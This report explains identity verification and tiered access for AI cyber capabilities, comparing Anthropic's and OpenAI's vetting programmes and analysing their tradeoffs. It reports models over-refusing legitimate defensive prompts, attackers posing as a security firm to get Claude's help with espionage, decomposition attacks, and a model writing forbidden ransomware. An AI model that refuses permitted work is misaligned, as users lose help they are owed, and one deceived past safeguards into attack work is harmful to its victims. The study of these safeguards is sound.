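# Identity verification and tiered access for powerful AI models: preventing misuse and protecting privacy

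## What are identity verification and tiered access?

Identity verification is an AI company's check, usually against a government document, that the person or organisation behind an account is who they claim to be. Tiered access means offering the same technology at several levels of permission, each with its own entry requirements and unlocked abilities. Companies combine the two to manage dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The standard example is finding exploitable flaws in software, which is useful to both the software's owner and an attacker. In 2026 the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes for cybersecurity work.

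Suppose a tester at a software firm receives a report of a flaw in the firm's own product. To check whether the flaw is real, she wants to run an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, against a test copy. She asks Claude, Anthropic's model, for help. On an ordinary account, Anthropic's safeguards may block the request. *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide to the company's vetting scheme, gives "validating exploits" as an example of work they may block. On an account that Anthropic has vetted, the same request falls within the lowest of three access tiers.

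The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a similar sequence that took place within a day. Its writer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to trace how a particular worm steals login tokens from developers' machines, and got a policy-violation notice with a link to an application form. The writer submitted the form at noon and received approval at 3:27 p.m. Now that Anthropic knew who was asking, Claude Code answered a nearly identical question about the same worm with a full technical breakdown.

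### Identity, login, permission and monitoring

The tester must pass several checks before she gets her answer, and she can pass one and still fail the next. The first is identity verification. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "identity proofing" and divides it into confirming that the evidence is genuine and confirming that it belongs to the applicant. The tester photographs her passport and may also have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, processes the images for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, driving licences stored on a phone, and employee badges.

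Authentication checks at each login that the person signing in is the one the company approved. The user proves control of something tied to the account, such as a password or a hardware key. A thief who gets the tester's password could use her account to ask for exploits, and her earlier passport check would not prevent it. OpenAI therefore also requires individuals in its scheme to own a FIDO2 security key, a small device that authenticates them cryptographically when they sign in. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to get one.

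Authorisation is the decision about what a logged-in user may do. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the document check and then seeing a message that the identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". The researcher, already a member of Anthropic's scheme, suspected a bug. That may have been right, but the message covers both identity and eligibility, so an applicant can't tell a technical fault from a decision. Even after a customer is approved, the change in access may not be automatic. On most of Anthropic's business products, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to the right people, and OpenAI leaves the looser safeguards off by default for approved customers.

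Know your customer (KYC), a duty taken from banking, is broader than these three. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, administers the American version and explains it in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. Banks must verify their customers' identities. When a customer is a company, they must also identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it and a person who controls it. They must understand the purpose of the relationship in order to build a risk profile, and keep monitoring for suspicious transactions.

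Those last duties address misuse that a passport or hardware key cannot prevent, such as a genuine, approved tester logging in six months later and starting to probe a rival's servers. According to BlueDot Impact, a group that teaches AI safety, an AI company that copied the banks would ask customers how they intend to use the model, work out what activity would look suspicious for each of them, monitor requests and answers, and report suspicious cases to the police.

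Helton (2026), who applied to Anthropic's scheme and waited a few days for approval, matches each banking duty to part of the scheme in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. The match is good for the identity check and weaker for the monitoring. A bank compares each customer's activity with what it expects of that customer, whereas the filter that stopped Helton's first request assessed the request itself. The legal duties also differ, because FinCEN's rule covers banks, mutual funds and brokers but not AI companies.

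### Where the controls sit

Identity verification and tiered access work only if the model stays on computers that the developer controls. Users of such a hosted model send requests over the internet and get answers back. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that the developer can then require a login, monitor how people use the model, block those who break the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone can run it on their own machine without approval. Users can then retrain the model to remove its safety behaviour, and the developer cannot take it back.

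A hosted model's weights can also become available by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI expected developers to release weights deliberately too. When it launched its vetting scheme, it predicted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many models with cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

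Developers of hosted models train them to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. They also run safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and flag those they rate as dangerous. Anthropic's classifier blocked the newsletter writer's question outright, while OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting flagged requests to a different model.

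Both layers struggle with grey-zone requests, whose harmfulness depends on who makes them and why. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could precede a repair or a break-in. A filter that has only the text of a request will either over-refuse, blocking legitimate work, or under-refuse, letting harmful requests through. In April 2026 PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the researcher Tim Becker had tried to resume several exploit-development sessions in Claude Code and met the same error each time. Material earlier in a conversation could trigger the block, so even harmless follow-ups failed and researchers had to start over. After Helton was approved, he also encountered under-refusal when Claude Code wrote ransomware for him, which the scheme forbids for everyone.

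Vetting shifts this balance for the people who pass it. OpenAI describes the benefit as "reduced refusals", which is accurate because some safeguards stay on for every customer. Anthropic lists activities that no tier unlocks, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

Data retention is the storing of customers' prompts and the model's answers. Some businesses negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), under which the AI company stores neither. This conflicts with the monitoring half of KYC, because investigators cannot review records that nobody kept. Anthropic requires retention for everyone in its cyber scheme except organisations that already have an exemption. OpenAI considers ZDR separately, so approval for cyber work does not include it.

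### What a check can establish

"Verifying" a user can mean confirming at least four different facts: the user's age, that the user is a unique human being, their legal identity, or their professional standing.

An age check can reveal very little to the AI company. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes one for users who show signs of being under 18. They can let the contractor Yoti estimate their age from a selfie, send Yoti an identity document, or share an "over 18" attribute from Yoti's app. Anthropic receives a pass or fail result and never sees the selfie or the document.

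Proving that someone is a unique human takes more work, though it need not involve a name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital credential for this purpose. The issuer, perhaps a government, gives each person at most one. The holder uses a different pseudonym with each online service, and nobody can link those pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. A service can therefore limit each person to one account and keep out anyone it has banned, without learning who they are.

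A legal-identity check ties the account to a named person through a passport or similar document, or to a company through its registered name, address and number. Professional standing concerns what that person or company does for a living. For the tier that covers offensive testing, Anthropic accepts evidence from a company's in-house team in the form of certifications such as OSCP (a qualification in offensive security), published research, conference talks, or a redacted report of a past test.

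These four facts differ greatly in how useful they are for controlling access to dangerous capabilities. Age is little help. OpenAI requires individual applicants to its cyber scheme to be 18, but adulthood is no evidence of good intentions. Uniqueness helps with enforcement, because it stops people from evading bans by opening new accounts or exceeding request limits by holding several. It doesn't prevent a first offence. Adler and colleagues were concerned with fake personas and swarms of bots, where the harm comes from numbers, but a single well-chosen exploit can do its damage from one account.

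Checking legal identity establishes who can be held responsible, which may deter people who have something to lose. But a valid passport doesn't tell the company whether the woman holding it is a security tester. Professional standing comes closest to showing this, but it is still a proxy. An offensive-security certificate shows that its holder knows how to attack a system, and a criminal could earn one. The tester's exploit is legitimate because the software's owner has permitted it. Anthropic addresses permission directly in its offensive-testing tier, where in-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, though Anthropic relies largely on the applicant's word for this.

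In practice, the schemes rely on both legal identity and professional standing, partly because a professional certificate names its holder. Anthropic tells applicants to make sure the name on their evidence matches the person or organisation being verified.

### From staged release to vetting

Whether a developer should withhold a language model, or give it to some people before others, became a public debate in February 2019. OpenAI had built GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs, and feared that people would use it for fake news, email impersonation and automated abuse on social media. The largest of its four versions had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the smallest version that February and the rest in stages over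 nine months, looking for misuse between releases.

OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions, under a legal agreement, through a restricted interface, or both. One of them, Cornell University, studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. This was vetting on a very small scale, and OpenAI negotiated with each partner separately.

Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse. This finding is limited because they mostly watched public forums, and they conceded that state-backed groups would be hard to observe. Meanwhile, a student group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could build one.

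Shevlane later argued that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was the wrong kind of control. OpenAI was choosing which information to hand over, but no amount of information about a dual-use technology lets people do only good things with it. The smaller versions were less dangerous because they were worse at everything. He instead proposed "structured access", in which people can use the tool only in certain ways, without getting a copy.

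Such a system needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may do what with the model, through either its design or procedures such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from bypassing the use controls by altering or copying the model. His main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through a hosted interface, with rules about permitted applications. He also briefly raised the possibility of "tiered access for different types of actors".

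OpenAI began asking for identity documents in April 2025, when it introduced a check called Verified Organization for businesses and developers who connect their own software to its models. Those who passed gained access to the most advanced models. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reports that the check originally required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) adds that some organisations might not qualify.

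OpenAI's stated reason was that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* also listed preventing intellectual property theft among the likely motives. IT Brew cited a report from that January that people believed to be linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface.

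Verified Organization checked legal identity and had a weak uniqueness rule, but it did not check professional standing. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it a "baby step" and said criminals could hijack the login of someone who had already passed, which is the authentication failure described above. OpenAI has since tightened the uniqueness rule. Under the current version, *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI checks businesses separately from individuals.

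In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections and acknowledged that they might sometimes catch legitimate queries. The accompanying safeguards plan included real-time classifiers to restrict model output, but Anthropic would let some users access models without those restrictions. Granting such exemptions requires a way to decide who qualifies. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which it described as "an identity and trust-based framework", in February 2026, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program followed in April.

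*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats these programmes as the consolidation of a habit that goes back to GPT-2. That seems right about the caution, but the mechanism has changed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and by the end of the year anyone could download the full model. The 2026 programmes give different people different levels of access, and a tester without the required documents stays on the lower tier until she can provide them or the company changes its rules.

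## Why check who is asking as well as what is asked?

The main argument for tying access to identity is that the text of a request often doesn't give a company enough information to judge it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), a short workshop paper, makes this argument most fully. Its example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer might need the answer, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies don't recognise it.

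This is a grey-zone request, and a system that checks only the wording must treat the two people alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Users can describe themselves in the chat, but anyone can claim to work in a vaccine lab. An outside check, such as an identity document, a university affiliation or a government certificate, is harder to fake. Wybitul concludes that companies should decide grey-zone requests using both the request and verified information about the user.

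OpenAI similarly wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the signs that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

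### How much can the request itself reveal?

Systems that judge requests by their text refuse some legitimate requests and answer some harmful ones. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 legitimate prompts that students had typed while defending live computer systems in an American college competition. The three models they tested refused 12.2 percent of the prompts, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. The models refused 43.8 percent of the prompts about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a machine before an attacker finds them. The models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to newer ones.

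More recent cybersecurity tests mostly found that models refuse too little. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, gave eight leading models a range of tasks that involved attacking websites, and six of them almost never refused. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, put 50 ambiguous questions from a security forum to eight models, and 301 of the 400 responses gave the requested help in full. The models also answered nearly all of the plainly benign questions.

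These errors might only show that companies need better filters. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, make that case. They ask companies to ignore what users say about their purpose and to score the technical substance of each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
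- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer supplies
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

One comparison involves two requests for a way to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a particular brand of network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same class. Under the five-property scheme, the network-device request is riskier, technically harder and rarer among legitimate users, so a company could refuse it and still answer the Windows one.

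A careful reading of content can therefore settle more cases than Wybitul's argument implies, but not all of them. Linder and colleagues accept that a user's true intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request, and they suggest extending their scheme with tiered access for verified users. They also concede that scoring requests one at a time misses decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful project into many harmless-looking questions. Wybitul is particularly concerned about these attacks because the attacker never has to ask for anything a content filter would recognise as harmful.

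There is good evidence that the context users type is unreliable. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary of a 2025 espionage campaign by the law firm Paul, Weiss, recounts that the attackers convinced Claude they were a security firm doing defensive testing. Linder and colleagues also show that three leading models refused a request, then complied with another for identical actions because its introduction was worded differently.

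Training models to distrust such claims can instead make them refuse honest users. In the competition data, the models refused 21.8 percent of prompts in which students mentioned their authorisation or defensive role, compared with 11.6 percent of other prompts. Students may have mentioned it more often when the task looked alarming, which would explain part of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded the same prompts to remove those statements, refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, so the honest explanations themselves apparently made refusal more likely.

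A company with no credential to check can do little for a user it has wrongly blocked. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT* advises such users to narrow the request, focus on a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary exploit details. If the blocks continue, they can write to customer support.

### Wybitul's design

Wybitul proposes that the system refuse grey-zone requests by default and let users unlock particular kinds of content by verifying themselves. Most content would stay open to everyone.

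The company and outside experts would first sort sensitive material into content categories by subject and risk. A topic such as handling a dangerous pathogen is too broad, so the experts would split it into parts, such as obtaining, growing and purifying the organism. They would then judge how often each part serves harmless and harmful ends. Wybitul cites as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose lists cover the ingredients of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves. He admits that some harmful knowledge may not divide so neatly, because every part of it may also be essential to harmless work.

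Each category then gets its own verification mechanism. In his pathogen biology example, basic knowledge requires no verification, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and an answer to the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. Commercial services can check a user's identity for a one-off cost of less than $2. He expects the identity check mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, while the certificate is meant to show that the holder can handle dangerous material responsibly.

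While the model is writing an answer, the system has to recognise which category the answer belongs to. Wybitul considers three ways of doing this:

- **Separate models.** Users without permission get a model that never learned the restricted material. This is hard to circumvent, but a company might have to maintain dozens of versions.
- **Expert modules.** A single model keeps its restricted knowledge in separate compartments, and the system checks the user's permissions whenever one of them activates. An attacker who stopped the compartment from activating would also lose the knowledge inside it. Nobody has built this, and Wybitul calls it entirely theoretical.
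- **Safeguard classifiers.** A second model labels the output, much as existing filters do. This is the most practical option, but the second model is often less capable than the one it watches, and attackers can exploit the difference.

The response depends on the risk and on the system's confidence in its label. When confidence is high, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. In borderline cases, it might answer but keep more detailed logs, or hold the answer for review. OpenAI already uses graduated responses like these. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay an answer to a suspect user while it runs further checks, then release or stop it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit access to a model once signs of suspicious activity pass a threshold.

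### How many requests would this affect?

To test whether the inconvenience would be tolerable, Wybitul imagines a very crude version of his system that demands verification for every question related to pathogens. He estimates that it would affect 0.85 percent of queries.

The figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which groups one million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude by topic and gives each topic's share of the total. Wybitul added up the shares of topics whose descriptions contained word fragments such as "virus", "bacteria", "immune" or "genom", excluding those that also contained "nutri", "agric" or a few other misleading terms. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98 percent. For comparison, he notes that an existing set of safeguard classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5 percent of queries, and he infers that companies would probably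 accept the extra friction.

The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Fragments such as "neuro" and "cell" match a lot of biology unrelated to pathogens, which inflates the figure. But the data omit business accounts and software connected directly to the model, where professional biologists may do much of their work. The average also doesn't show how uneven the burden would be, since most people would never face the check while a virologist might face it every day.

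The 0.85 percent figure also does not apply to cybersecurity, where ordinary programmers make grey-zone requests as part of their jobs. Linder and colleagues describe requests to scan code for common vulnerabilities and propose fixes as "quite common" among legitimate users. The models that Yang and colleagues tested answered three-quarters of ambiguous security questions in full, so a rule that refused such questions by default would take away help that people now get without showing identification.

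### Four ways verification can reduce misuse

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe how they would prevent severe harm from very capable AI. They note that societies prevent deliberate harm partly by making it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, and partly by deterring it, as with the threat of prison. They worry that AI could weaken both protections by giving more people the means to do serious damage and by helping them avoid detection. Verification might partly restore both, in four separate ways.

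**Exclusion** keeps malicious people from getting the capability. Shah and colleagues value it because it reduces the number of people who can try to get round the other safeguards. A cleverly worded prompt may stop a model from refusing, but it doesn't change whether the account has permission. Exclusion's effectiveness depends on how well the company's check separates malicious applicants from legitimate ones. A passport check alone excludes few people, since criminals can also have passports.

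**Deterrence** works on people who could pass an identity check but don't want their names attached to what they do with the model. It works even if the company can't tell good applicants from bad ones, but only if the applicant has something to lose. A state-backed group working from its own territory, for example, has little reason to fear a foreign police force.

**Attribution** lets investigators trace requests back to a person after harm has occurred. This requires that the company kept the records and that the identity on file is genuine. Attribution also supports deterrence, because having a name on file discourages misuse only if someone might later use it to trace the person.

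Identity checks also **make it harder for a banned user to return**. Anthropic may ban an account for repeatedly breaking its usage policy, among other reasons. If an email address is enough to open a new account, the user can return within minutes. If the company checks identity and permits one account per person, the user has to borrow, buy or forge another identity.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the policy case for KYC on similar grounds in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They worry about national security, particularly terrorists who might use AI to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, but they introduce KYC as a way to avoid restricting science too much. A verified virologist could get access to dual-use capabilities, while anonymous new accounts would keep the full safeguards. They add that KYC makes it harder for malicious users to get in, and that a company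 can revoke access from anyone who tries to defeat the safeguards. That person must then get past the identity check again to regain access.

They propose KYC as one layer among several, alongside refusal training, filters and government testing, each meant to catch some of what the others miss. They also consider it harder than the technical work. They list training models to refuse harmful requests among the "tame" problems, which have clear criteria for success, and validating KYC information among the "wicked" ones, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

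### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of verification. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access to a capability and 100 of them are malicious. Vetting lets through 5 percent of the malicious applicants and 80 percent of the legitimate ones. Some of the legitimate applicants who fail lack the right documents, and others give up partway.

| Policy | Legitimate users with access | Malicious users with access | People who undergo a check |
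|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 999,900 | 100 | 0 |
| Vetting | 799,920 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| Closed to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without vetting, there is one malicious user for every 9,999 legitimate ones. With vetting, there is one for every 159,984, so the odds that a given user is malicious are 16 times lower. That factor is the ratio of the two pass rates, 80% for legitimate applicants and 5% for malicious ones, so it doesn't depend on how many malicious people apply. But vetting also shuts out 199,980 legitimate users, about 2,100 for each of the 95 malicious applicants it stops.

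Whether this is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Let *h* be the harm done by each malicious user admitted, *b* the benefit lost for each legitimate user excluded, and *c* the privacy cost to each applicant. Vetting is better than open access when

95*h* > 199,980*b* + 1,000,000*c*

If *b* is $10 and *c* is $1, the right-hand side is $2,999,800, and *h* must exceed about $31,600. A ransomware attack on a hospital could easily cost more than that, while a prank on a school website probably wouldn't. Only harm that the person could not have done with another tool counts.

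The threshold is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. If only 10 of the million applicants were malicious, *h* would have to exceed about $316,000. If the company made its process easier, so that 95 percent of legitimate applicants passed and the malicious pass rate stayed at 5 percent, the threshold would fall to about $15,800. Reducing wrongful exclusions can therefore strengthen the case for vetting as much as catching more malicious applicants does. The calculation also leaves out people who never apply, which favours vetting if they are malicious but weakens the case for it if they are legitimate.

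If the company would otherwise close the capability to everyone, vetting gives access to 799,920 legitimate users, but it also admits five malicious ones and requires checking a million people. With the same values for *b* and *c*, vetting is better than closure as long as *h* is below about $1.4 million. On these invented numbers, open access is best for capabilities whose misuse does little harm, vetting for those in between, and closure for those whose misuse does the most harm.

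### Standing, insiders and mislabelled requests

The 5 percent pass rate in the example is an assumption, and there is reason to think real vetting would do worse, because credentials are only a proxy for intent. Wybitul's argument depends on verified context revealing "who made it and for what purpose", but his mechanisms mostly establish who is asking. A biosafety certificate doesn't show the company why its holder wants to know about surface proteins today.

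Shah and colleagues, like BlueDot Impact, suggest judging applicants' purpose by asking for a statement of intended use and monitoring whether their requests match it. They would also check lists of known terrorists, press coverage and the applicant's past requests. The statement alone is unverified, like any context typed into a prompt, and a dishonest applicant can write a good one. It becomes useful when the company compares it with later behaviour. For example, someone who claimed to be testing a payroll system and then asks about power-grid controllers has contradicted their statement.

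Insiders, such as a disgruntled tester at an approved firm, are a harder case because their credentials and stated job are both real. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people with access to sensitive knowledge about weapons of mass destruction undergo rigorous vetting and continuous monitoring, which suggests that even the strictest institutions don't assume an initial check stays valid. AI companies often have to rely on customers to check their own staff. Anthropic asks organisations applying for its offensive-testing tier to attest that they carry out background checks, so the quality of those checks depends on the employer.

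The scheme also depends on recognising which requests need a credential. If the classifier misses a dangerous request, the system won't ask for one, and if it flags harmless requests, people will have to prove their identity for ordinary tasks such as homework. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy paper on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, favours controls aimed specifically at cyber capabilities over cruder limits on the whole model, but cautions that such classifiers may need further research. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block even approved users from doing permitted security work while it refines them.

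If a classifier wrongly flags a legitimate user's request, verification can let that user carry on instead of being refused. It can also help against decomposition attacks, because a company that knows which requests come from the same person can examine them together. Shah and colleagues describe a similar tactic in banking. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers avoided the reports by splitting payments across days or accounts, until lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. An AI company can look for the same pattern among its own customers, but it can't see the pattern when someone spreads the questions over several companies.

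### Are legitimate users ever worse off?

Wybitul argues that verification need not burden honest people if a company asks for it only where it would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user can then verify and get the answer, or decline and be refused as before, so no legitimate user is worse off.

This reply is convincing about over-refusal. A verified account could have spared the students in the cyber defence competition refusals on legitimate work. The reply is weaker on safety. Wybitul writes that safety "need not be hurt" if the requirements are strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. But in the worked example, moving from closure to vetting admits five malicious users where there had been none, and stricter requirements would also exclude more of the people the scheme is meant to help.

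The reply fails completely when a company puts a check on something it used to provide freely. Wybitul accepts this. Using access controls against under-refusals restricts knowledge that people can already get, and he grants that even a perfect system would then burden legitimate users. He recommends that companies first try these controls on part of their traffic, measure the effect and adjust the strictness. He thinks the balance already favours restriction in pathogen biology, but not in every field.

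OpenAI's experience in early 2026 shows how easily a company can cross that line. When its safeguards flagged an account for suspicious cyber activity, the user could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable programming model, and regain it by joining Trusted Access for Cyber. A developer flagged by mistake had to verify their identity to recover access they had already had, rather than to gain something new. OpenAI acknowledged that joining "may not be a good fit for everyone" and planned to move in most cases to checks on individual requests, which would bring its practice closer to the one Wybitul defends.

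The reply can also fail over time, because it takes the company's refusals as given, and the company decides what to refuse. Once a vetted route exists, a company may feel less pressure to correct a filter that blocks too much, or may tighten the filter because serious users can verify. People who can't verify would then be refused help they could otherwise have had. In the forum thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher complained that OpenAI's tool was blocking ordinary work and that the suggested remedy, Trusted Access, seemed to be open only to people in the United States. If OpenAI would have blocked that work anyway, vetting has done the researcher no harm. But if it blocked the work because others could now get vetted access, the researcher is one of the 199,980 and is worse off because of vetting.

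## How do the cybersecurity access programmes work?

In 2026, Anthropic used vetting to gradually give defenders access to a model it was unwilling to release to the public. OpenAI was already selling its models to the public, and it used vetting to decide whose security requests the models should refuse less often. Both companies now run a lower tier for defenders and a higher one for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, but their rules differ enough that the same applicant can get more access from one company than from the other.

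### From fifty partners to individual applicants

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious software flaws. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that such abilities will soon spread to people who won't use them safely, and that defenders need to act first. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

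About 150 more organisations joined Project Glasswing on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also got access. Anthropic chose partners largely for what they defend. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

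Choosing partners this way works for 200 organisations but not for a whole profession. In the same June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It already had a second route, the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). Anyone could apply if the safeguards on Anthropic's public models were blocking their legitimate work. At first, the CVP had a single level of access, which did not include Mythos.

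On 6 October Anthropic replaced that single level with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and said Glasswing's members would move to the highest. Access has widened considerably since April, when about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. Independent researchers with an ordinary consumer subscription can now apply to use its successors, though those on Pro, the cheapest paid plan, must buy usage credits separately to do so.

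Google, Microsoft and Amazon are both partners in Anthropic's scheme and distributors, because they sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. Customers who use Claude through these services must link their cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal before applying. The CVP is mostly unavailable on Amazon's Bedrock service for now, because Anthropic by default requires human review of automated safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't yet support.

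### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts applicants by the work they want to do. Much of the upper two tiers concerns penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team is a group that does this while imitating real attackers. The terms in force in early December 2026 are as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
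|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised offensive testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
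| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Red Team controls plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The security controls protect against stolen logins, which an identity check can't prevent. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account without anyone signing in, so a thief who copies one can use it too. Replacing keys every week limits how long a stolen one works. From 15 December, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access, which a fake sign-in page can't capture, and will stop allowing long-lived keys.

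Anthropic enforces some of these rules through software. In the Claude Console, the control panel for business customers, a workspace stays inactive until its settings comply, and workspaces in the upper two tiers must have API keys switched off. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic relies on the organisation's attestation that it follows the other rules.

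Anthropic forbids customers in every tier to carry out extortion or denial-of-service attacks, destroy data or devices on a large scale, cause physical damage or interfere in elections. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose, though this rule catches only people who disclose their purpose. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

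Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 at different access tiers on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench evaluation, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Without CVP access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

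Defense Access therefore allows little of the work in this test, which suggests that most of the tasks were offensive. The filters made no difference to the result for Red Team customers. They may still stop the banned activities, which the published figures don't cover, but for ordinary offensive work Anthropic relies on its entry requirements and on monitoring afterwards. The model would do little to stop a dishonest firm that got into this tier.

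### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February and now calls it Daybreak. In August, it split the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the aim is to equip trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI introduced the tiers days after it delayed a model called Astra because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

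Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and confirming that a patch works. Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also varies the extra latitude by model, and Blue gives none on OpenAI's newest models.

| Model | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
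| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals after a separate approval |

A Blue member who wants fewer refusals has to use an older model. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until it does, members who want fewer refusals will fall a little further behind the newest model with each release. An Anthropic customer with Defense Access gets the newest models but is allowed to do less with them.

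The models with "Cyber" in their names are versions built for security work. All Red organisations may use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval from OpenAI, which must also verify the organisation's security setup. Requests made by software have to come from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere.

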